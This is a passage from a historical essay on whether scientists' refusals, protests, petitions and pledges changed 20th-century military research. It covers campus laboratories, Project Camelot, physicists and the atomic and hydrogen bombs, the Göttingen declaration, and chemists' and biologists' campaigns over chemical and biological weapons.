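MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defense and other military electronics, and the laboratory also went on working for the Pentagon. A comparison of only two laboratories doing different jobs proves little, but it shows no sign that separating from MIT reduced military work more than staying did.

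At Stanford, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969, and the university then moved to end secret research on campus. The university also owned the Stanford Research Institute, which had its own staff of roughly 3,000 and did a great deal of military research, including work on counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia. Many protesters wanted Stanford to take tighter control of the institute and forbid such projects, but the trustees made it independent in 1970, so the university could no longer impose those limits. The institute, later renamed SRI International, continued to work for the Pentagon's research agency on computer networks and artificial intelligence. From 1972 it also ran experiments, initially for the CIA, on whether psychics could describe distant places.

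A list of campus contracts would make both separations look like large cuts in military research, because the work disappears from the universities' accounts when the laboratory leaves. The laboratories' own budgets would be a better measure, but other changes also affected them in those years. The last Apollo landing was in December 1972, so Draper was losing space work just as it became independent. The Vietnam War was also winding down, and inflation was high. In 1969 Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct link to a specific military function. That rule would have cut some university grants even without student protests. The histories of particular projects are therefore more informative than the budgets, and at Draper they show work continuing on successive generations of the same kind of weapon.

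### Project Camelot and the move to contractors

Project Camelot differs from these cases because the government canceled it. The Army planned to spend several million dollars on a study of what causes revolutions and how governments could prevent them. It gave the job to the Special Operations Research Office, a center it funded at American University in Washington.

In 1965 Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist working in Chile, declined an invitation to take part in Project Camelot and showed the plans to Chilean colleagues. Chilean newspapers and politicians objected to a foreign army studying revolution in their region. The American ambassador, who had heard nothing about the project, complained to Washington. In July the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, canceled it before the main research began. The next month President Johnson gave the State Department power to review government-funded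 social research abroad.

One scholar's refusal therefore contributed to both a cancellation and a change of policy. But Galtung contributed mainly by revealing the plans. The Army could easily have found another sociologist, but it could do little about an angry Chilean senate and an embarrassed ambassador. The American Anthropological Association played no part in stopping Camelot, and did not adopt its statement on research ethics, which rejected secrecy, until 1967.

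The broader research program survived. Joy Rohde, a historian at the University of Michigan, followed the center's researchers in *Armed with Expertise* (2013). The center changed its name in 1966 and continued to study insurgency for the Army. Students and faculty at American University turned against it, and in 1969 the university cut ties with it. The center then became part of the American Institutes for Research, a private research organization. Rohde finds that campus opposition also pushed other military social research out of universities and into contract firms, many of them around Washington.

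Her account suggests the protests may have made the research worse by the protesters' own standards. At a university, colleagues could question a project and students could find out about it. Contract researchers had less outside scrutiny and depended on the Pentagon for their next job, so they had less reason to disagree with it. Campus protest wasn't the only cause of the shift to contractors. The Pentagon also wanted quick, practical answers, which professors were often slow to give, and contractors were already growing in other fields. Once that industry existed, a university's refusal had less effect. When the Army expanded the Human Terrain System four decades later, it recruited through a defense contractor.

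## Archives on physicists and nuclear weapons

Historians can use yearly counts of applications to show that scientists stayed away, but they need officials' papers from the time to learn whether officials noticed or cared. Many papers about early nuclear weapons are now open, and historians can compare them with participants' later, often self-serving accounts of the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and West Germany's decision not to build either. Refusers were easy to replace on the atomic bomb, harder to replace on the hydrogen bomb, and perhaps irreplaceable in West Germany.

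### One departure and one report, 1944–45

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came with a British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He wanted to ensure that Hitler would not be the only one with such a weapon. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up its own project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, an obituary by Holdren, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

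Los Alamos had thousands of staff and tested its first bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. His departure couldn't set an example for colleagues because the laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he not tell anyone why he was leaving. The chief had a file that accused Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets, and he demanded secrecy even after Rotblat showed that the file contained fabrications. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover's case for refusing rests partly on its influence on colleagues, which secrecy prevented here.

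Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that some wanted to see whether the theory was right, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He says most had no moral scruples at all. This harsh judgment of his colleagues makes his own choice look better. He wrote it 40 years afterwards without his wartime notes and letters, which had disappeared on a train to New York.

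In June 1945 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried persuasion instead. *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers* (Paldy, 1998) describes how a committee led by the physicist James Franck proposed a demonstration explosion to make Japan surrender before the United States used the bomb against it. Within days of the Franck Report, four senior physicists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

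The Chicago scientists had little labor left to withhold, because they had worked mainly on how to produce plutonium, and reactors in Washington State were already producing it. They also didn't threaten to stop work, and neither did the signers of Szilard's petition a month later. The government didn't need their advice either, since it could rely on more senior physicists who disagreed with them.

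### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusing light atoms, whereas an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. In physicists' 1940s design, called the Super, an atomic bomb would ignite a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

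The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, replied on October 30. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted an unconditional promise not to develop it, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. The committee nevertheless thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. In the same report, it recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use. So its members were advising against one weapon, and they neither refused to do military work nor asked other scientists to refuse.

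Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to President Truman that November, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), shows that officials worried about losing scientists. It warned that an all-out program would need the scientific community's support, and doubted that the program would get it unless leading scientists backed the policy. But it also told Truman that the Russians could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the United States.

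On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended that month. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York judges that the General Advisory Committee's opposition was basically correct, but its advice delayed the decision by three months at most.

### Did Los Alamos have trouble recruiting?

In October 1949, Teller asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the Second World War, to return full-time, but Bethe declined. He recalls his "greatest misgivings" about the invitation in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe 1989), an essay he wrote in 1954. He joined the work in the summer of 1950, hoping to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible to build, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. The Korean War, which had begun that June, may also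 have influenced him. Once a workable design existed, he helped develop it.

In October 1949 Fermi and Rabi called the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but by the following summer Fermi was doing calculations for it at Los Alamos.

*Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's dissertation *Igniting the Light Elements* (1998), is the fullest study of recruiting. She used laboratory records and the files of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. Teller visited several universities in early 1950 and told the committee's staff that he was "shocked at the icyness" of younger physicists. Many of them disliked the secrecy, the loyalty checks and the prospect of dealing with the FBI and politicians, and some had moral concerns about the bomb. Teller saw little hope of attracting famous scientists.

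John Manley, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave the committee's staff a similar account. He thought many good scientists found weapons of mass destruction morally repugnant and would work on them only if convinced that national defense required it. He also thought good people would stay away as long as the government's security rules kept them from learning how far the project had progressed.

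One can check these complaints against the size of the laboratory's Theoretical Division, which did the basic design work. The definitions vary slightly, because the counts for 1947 and 1948 include only theorists with experience in weapons design.

| Date | Theorists at Los Alamos | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 35 | Fitzpatrick |
| 1946 | 8 | Fitzpatrick |
| 1947 | 12 | Fitzpatrick |
| 1948 | 14 | Fitzpatrick |
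| End of 1949 | 22 | Fitzpatrick |
| End of 1950 | 35 | Bethe |
| 1954 | More than 50 | Bethe |

The division lost more than three-quarters of its theorists in 1946, three years before the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Bethe explains that the scientists felt they had done their duty and wanted to go back to teaching and open research. A housing shortage then slowed the recovery. In February 1948 Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, was reluctant to hire more staff because the town had nowhere for them to live.

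In 1950, when moral opposition to the hydrogen bomb should have hurt recruitment most, the division at Los Alamos grew by about 60 percent. Bethe attributes the growth to the large graduate programs that universities set up after the war. Some of the physicists who left Los Alamos in 1946 therefore trained the people who later worked there.

By contrast, Teller and his colleague John Wheeler reported in the summer of 1950 that the number of theoretical physicists had fallen. They may have written before that summer's recruits arrived, and they were also more concerned with quality than numbers. The laboratory planned to hire several hundred people, but Teller complained that most were new PhDs and that only about a tenth were theoretical physicists. Bradbury agreed that "we could use a Bethe or two", but considered new PhDs the only practical choice.

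Teller may have exaggerated his complaints, because he wanted the government to build a second weapons laboratory and blamed Los Alamos for its slow progress. In December 1951 he told the General Advisory Committee that a new laboratory would find it easier to recruit. Bradbury had the opposite motive, and he gave the growth figures for 1950 at a 1954 press conference held to defend his laboratory. Still, both men's statements fit a program that could hire enough physicists but few famous ones. The commission's fear that scientists would withhold their support came true only for some of the most eminent, and Bethe and Fermi had both changed their minds within a year.

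### The missing design

More theorists would have helped only if they had had a sound design to develop. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant, Cornelius Everett, checked by hand the 1946 calculations the Super depended on and found them wrong. The bomb would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had thought. Ulam and Fermi then found further problems. By January 1951 Teller had no way to make the Super work.

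A different design solved the problem. Ulam and Teller described half of the new idea in a secret paper in March 1951, and Teller added the other half within a month. Los Alamos tested the first device of this kind on November 1, 1952. Three years earlier, the committee had predicted that success might take five years.

Bethe concludes that a shortage of people did not delay the hydrogen bomb. He argues that extra theorists before 1951 would have worked on the Super, and that nobody could have foreseen the design that replaced it. The laboratory also had no atomic bombs advanced enough to ignite a hydrogen bomb until 1950 or 1951, and no computers fast enough until slightly later. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, another chapter of Fitzpatrick's dissertation, also treats computing and nuclear materials as separate obstacles.

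Fitzpatrick gives staffing more weight, arguing that the small staff of the late 1940s kept Los Alamos from discovering other designs. That is plausible, since it took only two people to expose the Super's main flaw. A larger group might have done so in 1947 and started looking elsewhere. But the staff was small because scientists had gone home after the war and housing was short. Even if Fitzpatrick is right, the scientists who turned Teller down in 1950 did not cause that delay.

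Bethe was not neutral. He wrote his essay in answer to a book that gave Los Alamos no credit for the hydrogen bomb, and in the same year a government board considered charges that Oppenheimer had held the bomb back. The board concluded that opposition from Oppenheimer and others had delayed the start of a concerted effort. Even if that is true, the bomb itself may not have come any later, because an earlier start would have meant more work on the Super.

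The 1949 documents also contradict some later accounts. According to testimony at Oppenheimer's hearing, which Bethe quotes with approval, the committee would never have opposed the bomb if the 1951 design had existed in 1949. Yet in 1949 the majority wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", citing the danger to mankind. The technical obstacle was only one of their objections, though probably the easier one to defend in 1954.

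Teller also remembered events in a way that favored him. In a 1994 interview, he claimed that he had changed the committee's mind about the hydrogen bomb in 20 minutes at a meeting in June 1951. Fitzpatrick found no evidence that the committee had planned to reject the new design, and Bethe writes that most people at the meeting already knew about it.

### The Göttingen declaration

In West Germany, the refusers were much harder to replace. The eighteen signers of the Göttingen declaration of April 12, 1957 included Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They wrote that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons in any way, but they would keep helping with peaceful nuclear energy. Like the American physicists' pledge of 1985–86, the refusal bound only its signers. One signer, Walther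 Gerlach, chaired the association of German physical societies, but he signed as an individual.

Most of the signers had already refused in private. In November 1956 a group of them wrote to Franz Josef Strauss, the defense minister, that they would not help produce nuclear weapons. They asked for a binding assurance that the government had no such plans. When they met in January 1957, Strauss berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. He also told them that the government wanted a large nuclear force for NATO in Europe, but not nuclear weapons under national control. Some of the physicists doubted him because he had earlier given them the impression that he wanted German bombs, when they drank wine together after committee meetings.

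The physicists went public after Chancellor Konrad Adenauer said on April 5 that tactical nuclear weapons were a further development of artillery. Drawing partly on unpublished records of his talks with foreign officials, Geppert and Löttel (2025) argue in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* that he meant to calm the public. He already doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war to defend West Germany, and he wanted NATO's European forces to have their own means of delivering nuclear weapons.

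Adenauer first dismissed the declaration, saying on the day it came out that advice to renounce nuclear weapons had nothing to do with scientific knowledge and was purely a matter of foreign and military policy. But he wanted to end the quarrel before it dominated the campaign for the September election. On April 17 he met five of the physicists. In a joint statement, the government said it would still produce no nuclear weapons of its own and so had no reason to ask German physicists to help develop any.

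The word "still" matters because Adenauer had already given up the right to make nuclear weapons on West German soil in October 1954. In return, the Western powers ended the occupation and let West Germany join NATO. The physicists had therefore obtained a public repetition of an existing promise. They had refused to work on a program that did not exist, and some of them said publicly that nobody had asked them to build a bomb.

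The physicists failed in their wider demand that West Germany renounce the possession of nuclear weapons of every kind. In May 1957 the government secretly accepted an American plan to equip NATO members with delivery systems for warheads that the United States would control. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in September. The University of Göttingen treats the physicists' declaration as the signal for the "fight the nuclear death" movement, which spread across the country in 1958. Parliament nevertheless approved nuclear-capable arms that March, and by 1963 the army had short-range missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads.

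The German Physical Society claimed in *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release for the declaration's fiftieth anniversary, that the debate over the declaration contributed substantially to Germany's not becoming a nuclear power. The society was celebrating its own profession, and the sequence of events doesn't support so strong a claim. West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons in 1954, more than two years before the declaration, and its government went on exploring ways around that promise after the declaration. From November 1957 Strauss negotiated with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons jointly. The promise covered only production on West German soil, and French physicists could have done work that the eighteen refused. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in 1958.

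Historians disagree about what Adenauer wanted. According to Geppert and Löttel, some think he reluctantly accepted the 1954 promise because joining the West required it, while others think he secretly meant to make West Germany an independent nuclear power. Geppert and Löttel doubt that the records prove either a settled plan to arm or a permanent renunciation. Adenauer was wary of giving his fellow Germans the bomb because he considered them unstable, but he also feared lasting dependence on the United States. From the summer of 1956 he suggested more and more openly that a fundamental change in circumstances could release West Germany from its promise. In January 1963 he told de Gaulle that Germany did not want atomic bombs unless world events forced it to.

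Under either interpretation, the treaty and the allies explain most of the outcome. West Germany depended on American protection, and openly breaking the 1954 promise would have endangered that protection. American and Soviet pressure later led it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The physicists' refusal would have mattered most if those limits had weakened and a chancellor had ordered a bomb, because he would have had to do without the country's best-known nuclear scientists. No chancellor gave that order. The declaration may have made such an order less likely by making it politically harder to give, but in his known remarks to foreign leaders, Adenauer dwelt on the Soviet threat and the reliability of the Americans.

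## Archives on chemical and biological weapons

The Göttingen physicists asked their government to give up a weapon. In the 1920s the American Chemical Society asked its government to keep one.

### The chemists' case for poison gas

The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, bans the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but it does not stop countries from making or storing either. American delegates had proposed the language on gas, and in 1922 the Senate had approved a treaty with nearly the same language on gas by 72 votes to none. That treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but the vote suggested that the Senate would easily approve the protocol.

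In August 1925 the American Chemical Society's council passed a resolution against the Geneva Protocol. Chemists at the society's meeting in Los Angeles argued that gas was more humane than older weapons and that a ban would hamper defense research. The society then lobbied every senator. Edgar Fahs Smith, who had led a subcommittee on chemical weapons at the earlier disarmament conference, visited President Coolidge to speak against the protocol. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met the society's representatives in November 1926 but could not reach a compromise. The Senate debated the protocol briefly in December, and the protocol's backers then gave up without a vote because they could not get the required two-thirds majority.

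The society was partly defending an employer of its members, at least 500 of whom had served in the Chemical Warfare Service. This Army branch had made gas in the First World War and was struggling to survive in peacetime. The society sought to make gas weapons seem more legitimate by lobbying for them, since senators could now cite civilian experts as well as the Army's own chemists. Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana argued for the society's position on the Senate floor.

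Historians give the society only part of the credit for the protocol's defeat. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969), the Harvard biologist Meselson lists it among the organizers of the opposition, along with the Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion and parts of the chemical industry. He adds that the Coolidge administration did almost nothing to win support. In *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968), the historian Frederick Brown treats the defeat as close to inevitable, because senators would not accept a limit on American weapons unless they thought it served the country.

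The Senate easily approved the 1922 treaty, which suggests that the protocol's failure was not inevitable. The treaty's opponents had little time to organize because the vote came only seven weeks after the signing, whereas the Senate didn't debate the protocol until almost 18 months after it was signed. Organized lobbying probably explains much of the difference in outcome, but the chemists, the veterans and the Army branch all lobbied at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the protocol would have passed without the chemists' lobbying.

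The society's opposition also can't account for the whole delay until 1975. President Truman withdrew the protocol in 1947 along with other neglected treaties, and no president asked the Senate to approve it again until Richard Nixon did in 1970. The society changed sides a few weeks later, with a resolution that endorsed the White House's request and replaced the resolution of August 1925. The society's president, Alan Nixon (1973), quoted the new resolution in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

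By then the Vietnam War was the obstacle to ratification. The White House maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and leading senators disagreed. In June 1973 the society's board sided with the senators, with one dissenting vote. The society had earlier helped to block the protocol, but it now wanted a stricter version than the president did. In December 1974 the Ford administration offered to restrict its use of tear gas and herbicides, and the American Chemical Society (1974) wrote to the committee to praise the terms. The Senate consented that month.

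### A petition to President Johnson

In 1966 Meselson and John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, organized a letter asking President Johnson to stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. It also asked him to declare that the United States would never be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. According to Kramer's report in Harvard's student newspaper, *Scientists Consider, And Act On, Dangers of Biological Warfare*, the White House received a copy with 22 signatures in August. The organizers then mailed about 3,000 copies, mostly to members of the Federation of American Scientists, and got back more than 5,000 signatures. Over 100 of the signers belonged to the National Academy of Sciences.

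The signers of the letter requested a new policy, but none of them promised to refuse any work. Kramer points out that the organizers had not helped to develop the weapons, unlike the physicists who campaigned after the Second World War. The organizers had no labor to withdraw, so any effect had to come from their reputations or arguments.

Johnson did not grant the main request. American forces had been using CS, a strong tear gas, in Vietnam since 1965. By Meselson's count, they had released about 7,000 tons of it by September 1969. They used most of it in ordinary combat, such as to drive soldiers out of cover and into artillery fire.

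There is slightly more evidence that the petitioners influenced policy on first use. In *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, Wright (1990) notes that American officials began saying in the mid-1960s that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical or biological agents, and she thinks criticism may have prompted these statements. But President Eisenhower had said in 1960 that his own instinct was not to use such weapons first, so the new statements were not a great change.

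### The microbiologists and Fort Detrick

The Army did its biological weapons research at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It had many supporters in the American Society for Microbiology, which had about 12,000 members in 1968. Riley Housewright, the society's president in 1966, was also Detrick's scientific director, and several other presidents had worked there or advised it. The society also ran a committee to advise Detrick, and the committee's members needed security clearances. Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, a history based largely on the society's archives, found that many members in California first learned of this committee in January 1967, from articles by the journalist Elinor Langer in *Science*.

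At the society's annual meeting that May, a group from New York moved to dissolve the committee on moral grounds. They lost by roughly 300 votes to 30. In November the committee's members voted unanimously to recommend dissolving it, but for different reasons. Its chairman, James Moulder, thought a scientific society should not have a standing committee for any government agency. Others supported Detrick and thought the committee had become useless to it. One of them, Joe Wilson of the University of Wisconsin, wrote that nobody could give real advice by meeting for two days a year.

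The society's leaders accepted the recommendation in May 1968. Then Salvador Luria, the new president and an opponent of biological weapons, praised the decision in his banquet speech as an ethical stand, but the audience did not applaud. The next day the society's governing council voted 172 to 58 to bring the committee back, and one speaker reminded his colleagues that Detrick had advanced many of their careers. Luria arranged a postal ballot of a wider council and kept ethics out of the argument. The committee's opponents won, and in October the society told Housewright that it had dissolved the committee.

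In this society, arguing against weapons work on moral grounds lost votes. The members agreed to withdraw only when they could treat withdrawal as a matter of professional convenience, so the decision is a poor example of a refusal. The military also lost very little by it. Erling Ordal, a former chairman, wrote that after several Pentagon reorganizations the committee no longer advised anyone with much authority.

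Detrick had invited 20 speakers to a genetics symposium for its 25th anniversary. That same spring, scientists at Rockefeller University and New York's Public Health Research Institute campaigned against the event, and 16 of the 20 withdrew, a rare case where the number of withdrawals is known. The symposium went ahead with some substitutes from among Detrick's friends, including a member of the advisory committee. The protest embarrassed Detrick more than it slowed any research, and the speakers who withdrew were giving up a talk rather than a job or a grant.

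Detrick became more cautious afterwards. In 1969 it canceled its exhibit at the microbiologists' annual meeting, where protesters led by David Baltimore and Alice Huang of MIT held their own sessions. More than 400 people came to hear Meselson speak, by the protesters' estimate, and 60 joined their group.

None of this seems to have left Detrick short of scientists. It still had nearly 1,500 employees when Nixon ended its main task in November 1969. It lost hundreds of them over the following year, while officials argued about what to do with the site. They left because the government had canceled the program, not because they refused to work on it. The microbiologists' society welcomed Nixon's decision, then lobbied the Pentagon over how Detrick was laying off the society's members.

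### The review of 1969

Nixon's government took seven months to decide to end the U.S. biological warfare programs. The papers on that decision are now largely open, and Wampler (2001) published many of them in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

The review began in the Pentagon on April 30, 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected growing criticism of the government's programs. Kissinger agreed on May 9, and on May 28 he ordered the study from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the arms control agency.

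Laird had good reason to expect trouble. In 1968 nerve gas from a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep. Congress held hearings in the spring of 1969 on how the Army tested, moved and dumped chemical weapons. That summer, Wright reports, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research, and in August Congress restricted open-air tests. Meanwhile, Britain was proposing a treaty to ban biological weapons.

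Over the summer, the president's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Meselson, who had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, sent him papers with a similar message. The Defense Department was slow to contribute. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, officials complained about the delay and Kissinger moved the deadline to October. The American ambassador to the United Nations warned him that the delegation would struggle without a settled position.

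On October 22 Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, urged Kissinger to finish quickly and endorsed the outside scientists' recommendation. DuBridge wrote that if Nixon agreed, he should publicize the decision widely to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". At the end of the month, officials from different agencies argued over a draft report. National Security Council staff told them that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

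The final report, dated November 10, offered a choice of keeping lethal germ weapons, keeping only those meant to disable people, or keeping only research. By November 17 Laird favored research for defense and to guard against technological surprise, and a senior State Department official advised the secretary of state to support him. The National Security Council met the next day. On November 25 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defense, and ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons produced by living things.

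This is an almost complete cancellation on the ladder of outcomes, but a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small store of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order.

### Advice, protest and military value

The State Department's summaries cover treaties, allies and the Soviet Union, but not any trouble hiring biologists. The summaries are brief, so this omission alone proves little. But Detrick's payroll also suggests that hiring wasn't a problem, and an agency defending a program usually tells the White House if it can't find staff. The scientists who influenced the review did so by advising the government or stirring up public controversy.

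The controversy best explains the timing of the review. Laird wrote his request before Meselson wrote his September paper and before the science advisers finished their study, citing expected criticism as his reason. Nixon also wanted credit for the result. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it. According to Vogel, the government's internal review concluded that protests like those at the microbiologists' meetings had made germ weapons research a political embarrassment with little military benefit. But the microbiologists were a small part of that protest. The sheep deaths, the war in Vietnam and hostile senators would have worried Laird even if the microbiologists' society had kept its committee.

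Scientists' advice seems to have had more influence on Nixon's decision. Meselson wrote in his September paper that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people over several thousand square miles. But he argued that the United States "would lose nothing" by giving up germ weapons, because it could already destroy an enemy's population with nuclear weapons. Poorer countries had much more to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and an American program encouraged them to build one. Wright found the same reasoning in a 1969 talk by Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser. This influence came through the information route, from people who were willing to help the government. Meselson, for example, had visited Detrick as a consultant to the arms control agency.

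The military had its own doubts about germ weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the weather makes their spread hard to predict, and an epidemic might reach friendly troops. When officials reviewed toxins in December 1969, the Army had 23,000 cartridges of deadly botulinum toxin, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only a different one, which causes severe food poisoning, deserved more research. The Joint Chiefs were less willing than Laird to give up germ weapons altogether, but they had nuclear weapons for destroying cities and conventional ones for fighting armies.

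*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a reason to distrust official claims that biological weapons had little military value. Secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and the reviewer suspects that Nixon wanted other countries to believe otherwise so that they wouldn't build a "poor man's atomic bomb". This is compatible with Meselson's argument, because a nuclear power can gain more from keeping an effective weapon away from other countries than from having it.

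Comparing the weapons Nixon gave up with those he kept helps separate the influence of protest from that of military value. The 1966 petition was mainly about chemicals in Vietnam, which were also what most critics at home and abroad objected to, but Nixon kept them. The formal order, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, exempted tear gas and herbicides from the new limits and kept lethal chemical weapons as a deterrent. It also abolished the combined term "chemical and biological warfare", as Defense Secretary Laird had wanted. Nixon gave up the weapons that Laird was ready to lose, whereas the most hated weapons should have gone first if protest had decided the matter.

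Britain abandoned its offensive biological program in the 1950s, as it was acquiring nuclear weapons, without a scientists' campaign on the American scale. This suggests the American program might also have ended eventually without one. But the American program outlasted Britain's by more than a decade, and nobody at the top of the government examined it closely until public controversy made it a political problem. The critics most likely brought forward the decision to end it, perhaps by years.

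### The pledge of the 1980s

Spending on chemical and biological programs fell until 1975, to its lowest point since the Second World War, and then recovered. Wald's *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?* reports that the Defense Department's funding for biological warfare research grew fivefold between 1981 and 1987. Officials described the work as defensive, and much of it involved vaccines. George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, replied that an attacker would also need to vaccinate its own people first. Biologists had further cause for concern because genetic engineering, which barely existed in 1969, might make germs more dangerous.

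A group of biologists and chemists responded with a pledge, which they circulated with help from the Council for Responsible Genetics, an advocacy organization in Boston. The signers said they "oppose the use of our research for military purposes". They warned that military interest in biotechnology might lead to another arms race, and said that biomedical research "should support rather than threaten life". They promised "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents.

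The promise is narrower than the declaration before it. A biologist with an Army grant to develop a vaccine could sign in good conscience, because she was not knowingly developing a weapon. The United States had officially done no offensive biological work since 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that grew out of the British proposal, had banned such work since 1975. Most signers, like the Göttingen physicists, were refusing work that their government was not asking them to do. The part on chemical weapons had more force, because the United States began making nerve gas weapons again in December 1987.

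By October 1989 the pledge's organizers had collected more than 800 American signatures. Eight hundred people would have been less than 7 percent of the American Society for Microbiology's membership in 1968, and the pledge was also open to chemists and other biologists. The effect of a pledge with so few signers would be hard to detect in staffing records.

No published count shows how many biologists turned down military grants because of the pledge, or whether any project lacked staff as a result. The growth in spending doesn't settle the question, because much of it came before most people signed, and funding from Congress doesn't show whether laboratories could fill their posts. But after the anthrax letters of 2001, the federal government raised its spending on biological defense to several billion dollars a year, and universities competed for it. If the pledge had created a norm against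 such work, it was too weak to stop universities from seeking this money.

The organizers also planned to take the signatures to a 1991 conference on the Biological Weapons Convention and ask for stronger checks on whether countries obeyed it. The governments had already put verification on the agenda at their previous conference. In 1991 they set up a group of experts to study it, and they later spent years negotiating an inspection agreement, which the United States rejected in July 2001.

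### The fight over Dugway

The same organization, then called the Committee for Responsible Genetics, had more success opposing a laboratory that the Army wanted at Dugway in the mid-1980s to test protective equipment against airborne germs and toxins. In February 1985 it asked prominent scientists, lawyers, physicians and clergy to endorse a statement calling on Congress to withdraw its approval of the laboratory and investigate the whole biological defense program (Committee for Responsible Genetics, 1985). About 60 people, mostly biologists, had already endorsed it.

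The committee argued that the Army could test masks and detectors just as well with harmless microbes that behave like dangerous ones. It also warned that the laboratory would "almost inevitably" prompt the Soviet Union to do similar research. This warning was weaker than the committee could have known, because the Soviet Union already had a huge secret program.

A court did more than Congress to stop the Army. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and in May 1985 a federal judge halted the project because the Army had not properly assessed the environmental risks. The Army prepared a fuller study, which alarmed many people in Utah. In 1988 it dropped its plan for a laboratory of the highest containment level, the kind that can handle incurable diseases, and settled for one a level lower, which it built in the 1990s.

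The opponents therefore won a delay of several years and a change in terms. Biologists helped by explaining the risks in public, and their criticism probably made the lawsuit and the local opposition more credible. But the judge acted on environmental law, which would have applied whether or not biologists were willing to work at Dugway.

### The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act

The Council's clearest achievement was a U.S. law banning biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member country to ban the weapons within its own territory. Britain passed such a law in 1974, but the United States joined the treaty in 1975 without one, so no federal law specifically prohibited Americans from making biological weapons in the country.

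Francis Boyle, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has written that he drafted a bill for the Council to fill this gap. Congress passed it as the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, without recorded opposition, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in May 1990. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce, stockpile or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon.

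This counts as a changed law on the ladder. The Council deserves a good deal of credit, since the government had not acted on the matter for about ten years before the Council took it up. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Kurdish civilians in 1988 also helped the bill, and fear of terrorism made it easy to support.

The pledge played little visible part in the act's passage. Legislators needed a draft, a sponsor and a reason to act, and 800 biologists' promises about their own careers did not directly supply any of these. The act also did not restrict the growing defense program, because it exempts work for protective or peaceful purposes. Critics such as Wald had complained that defensive and offensive research can look identical in the laboratory. The act resolves that problem by distinguishing them by the researcher's intent, much as the pledge did with the word "knowingly".

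### Recruiting in secret

Biological weapons programs have rarely lacked biologists, even when many in the profession found the weapons repugnant. Secrecy is part of the reason. Ira Baldwin, who later ran Detrick's research in the Second World War, first heard of the project at a meeting in December 1942, after an Army colonel summoned him to Washington. His colleagues did not know about the job, so they could hardly have talked him out of it.

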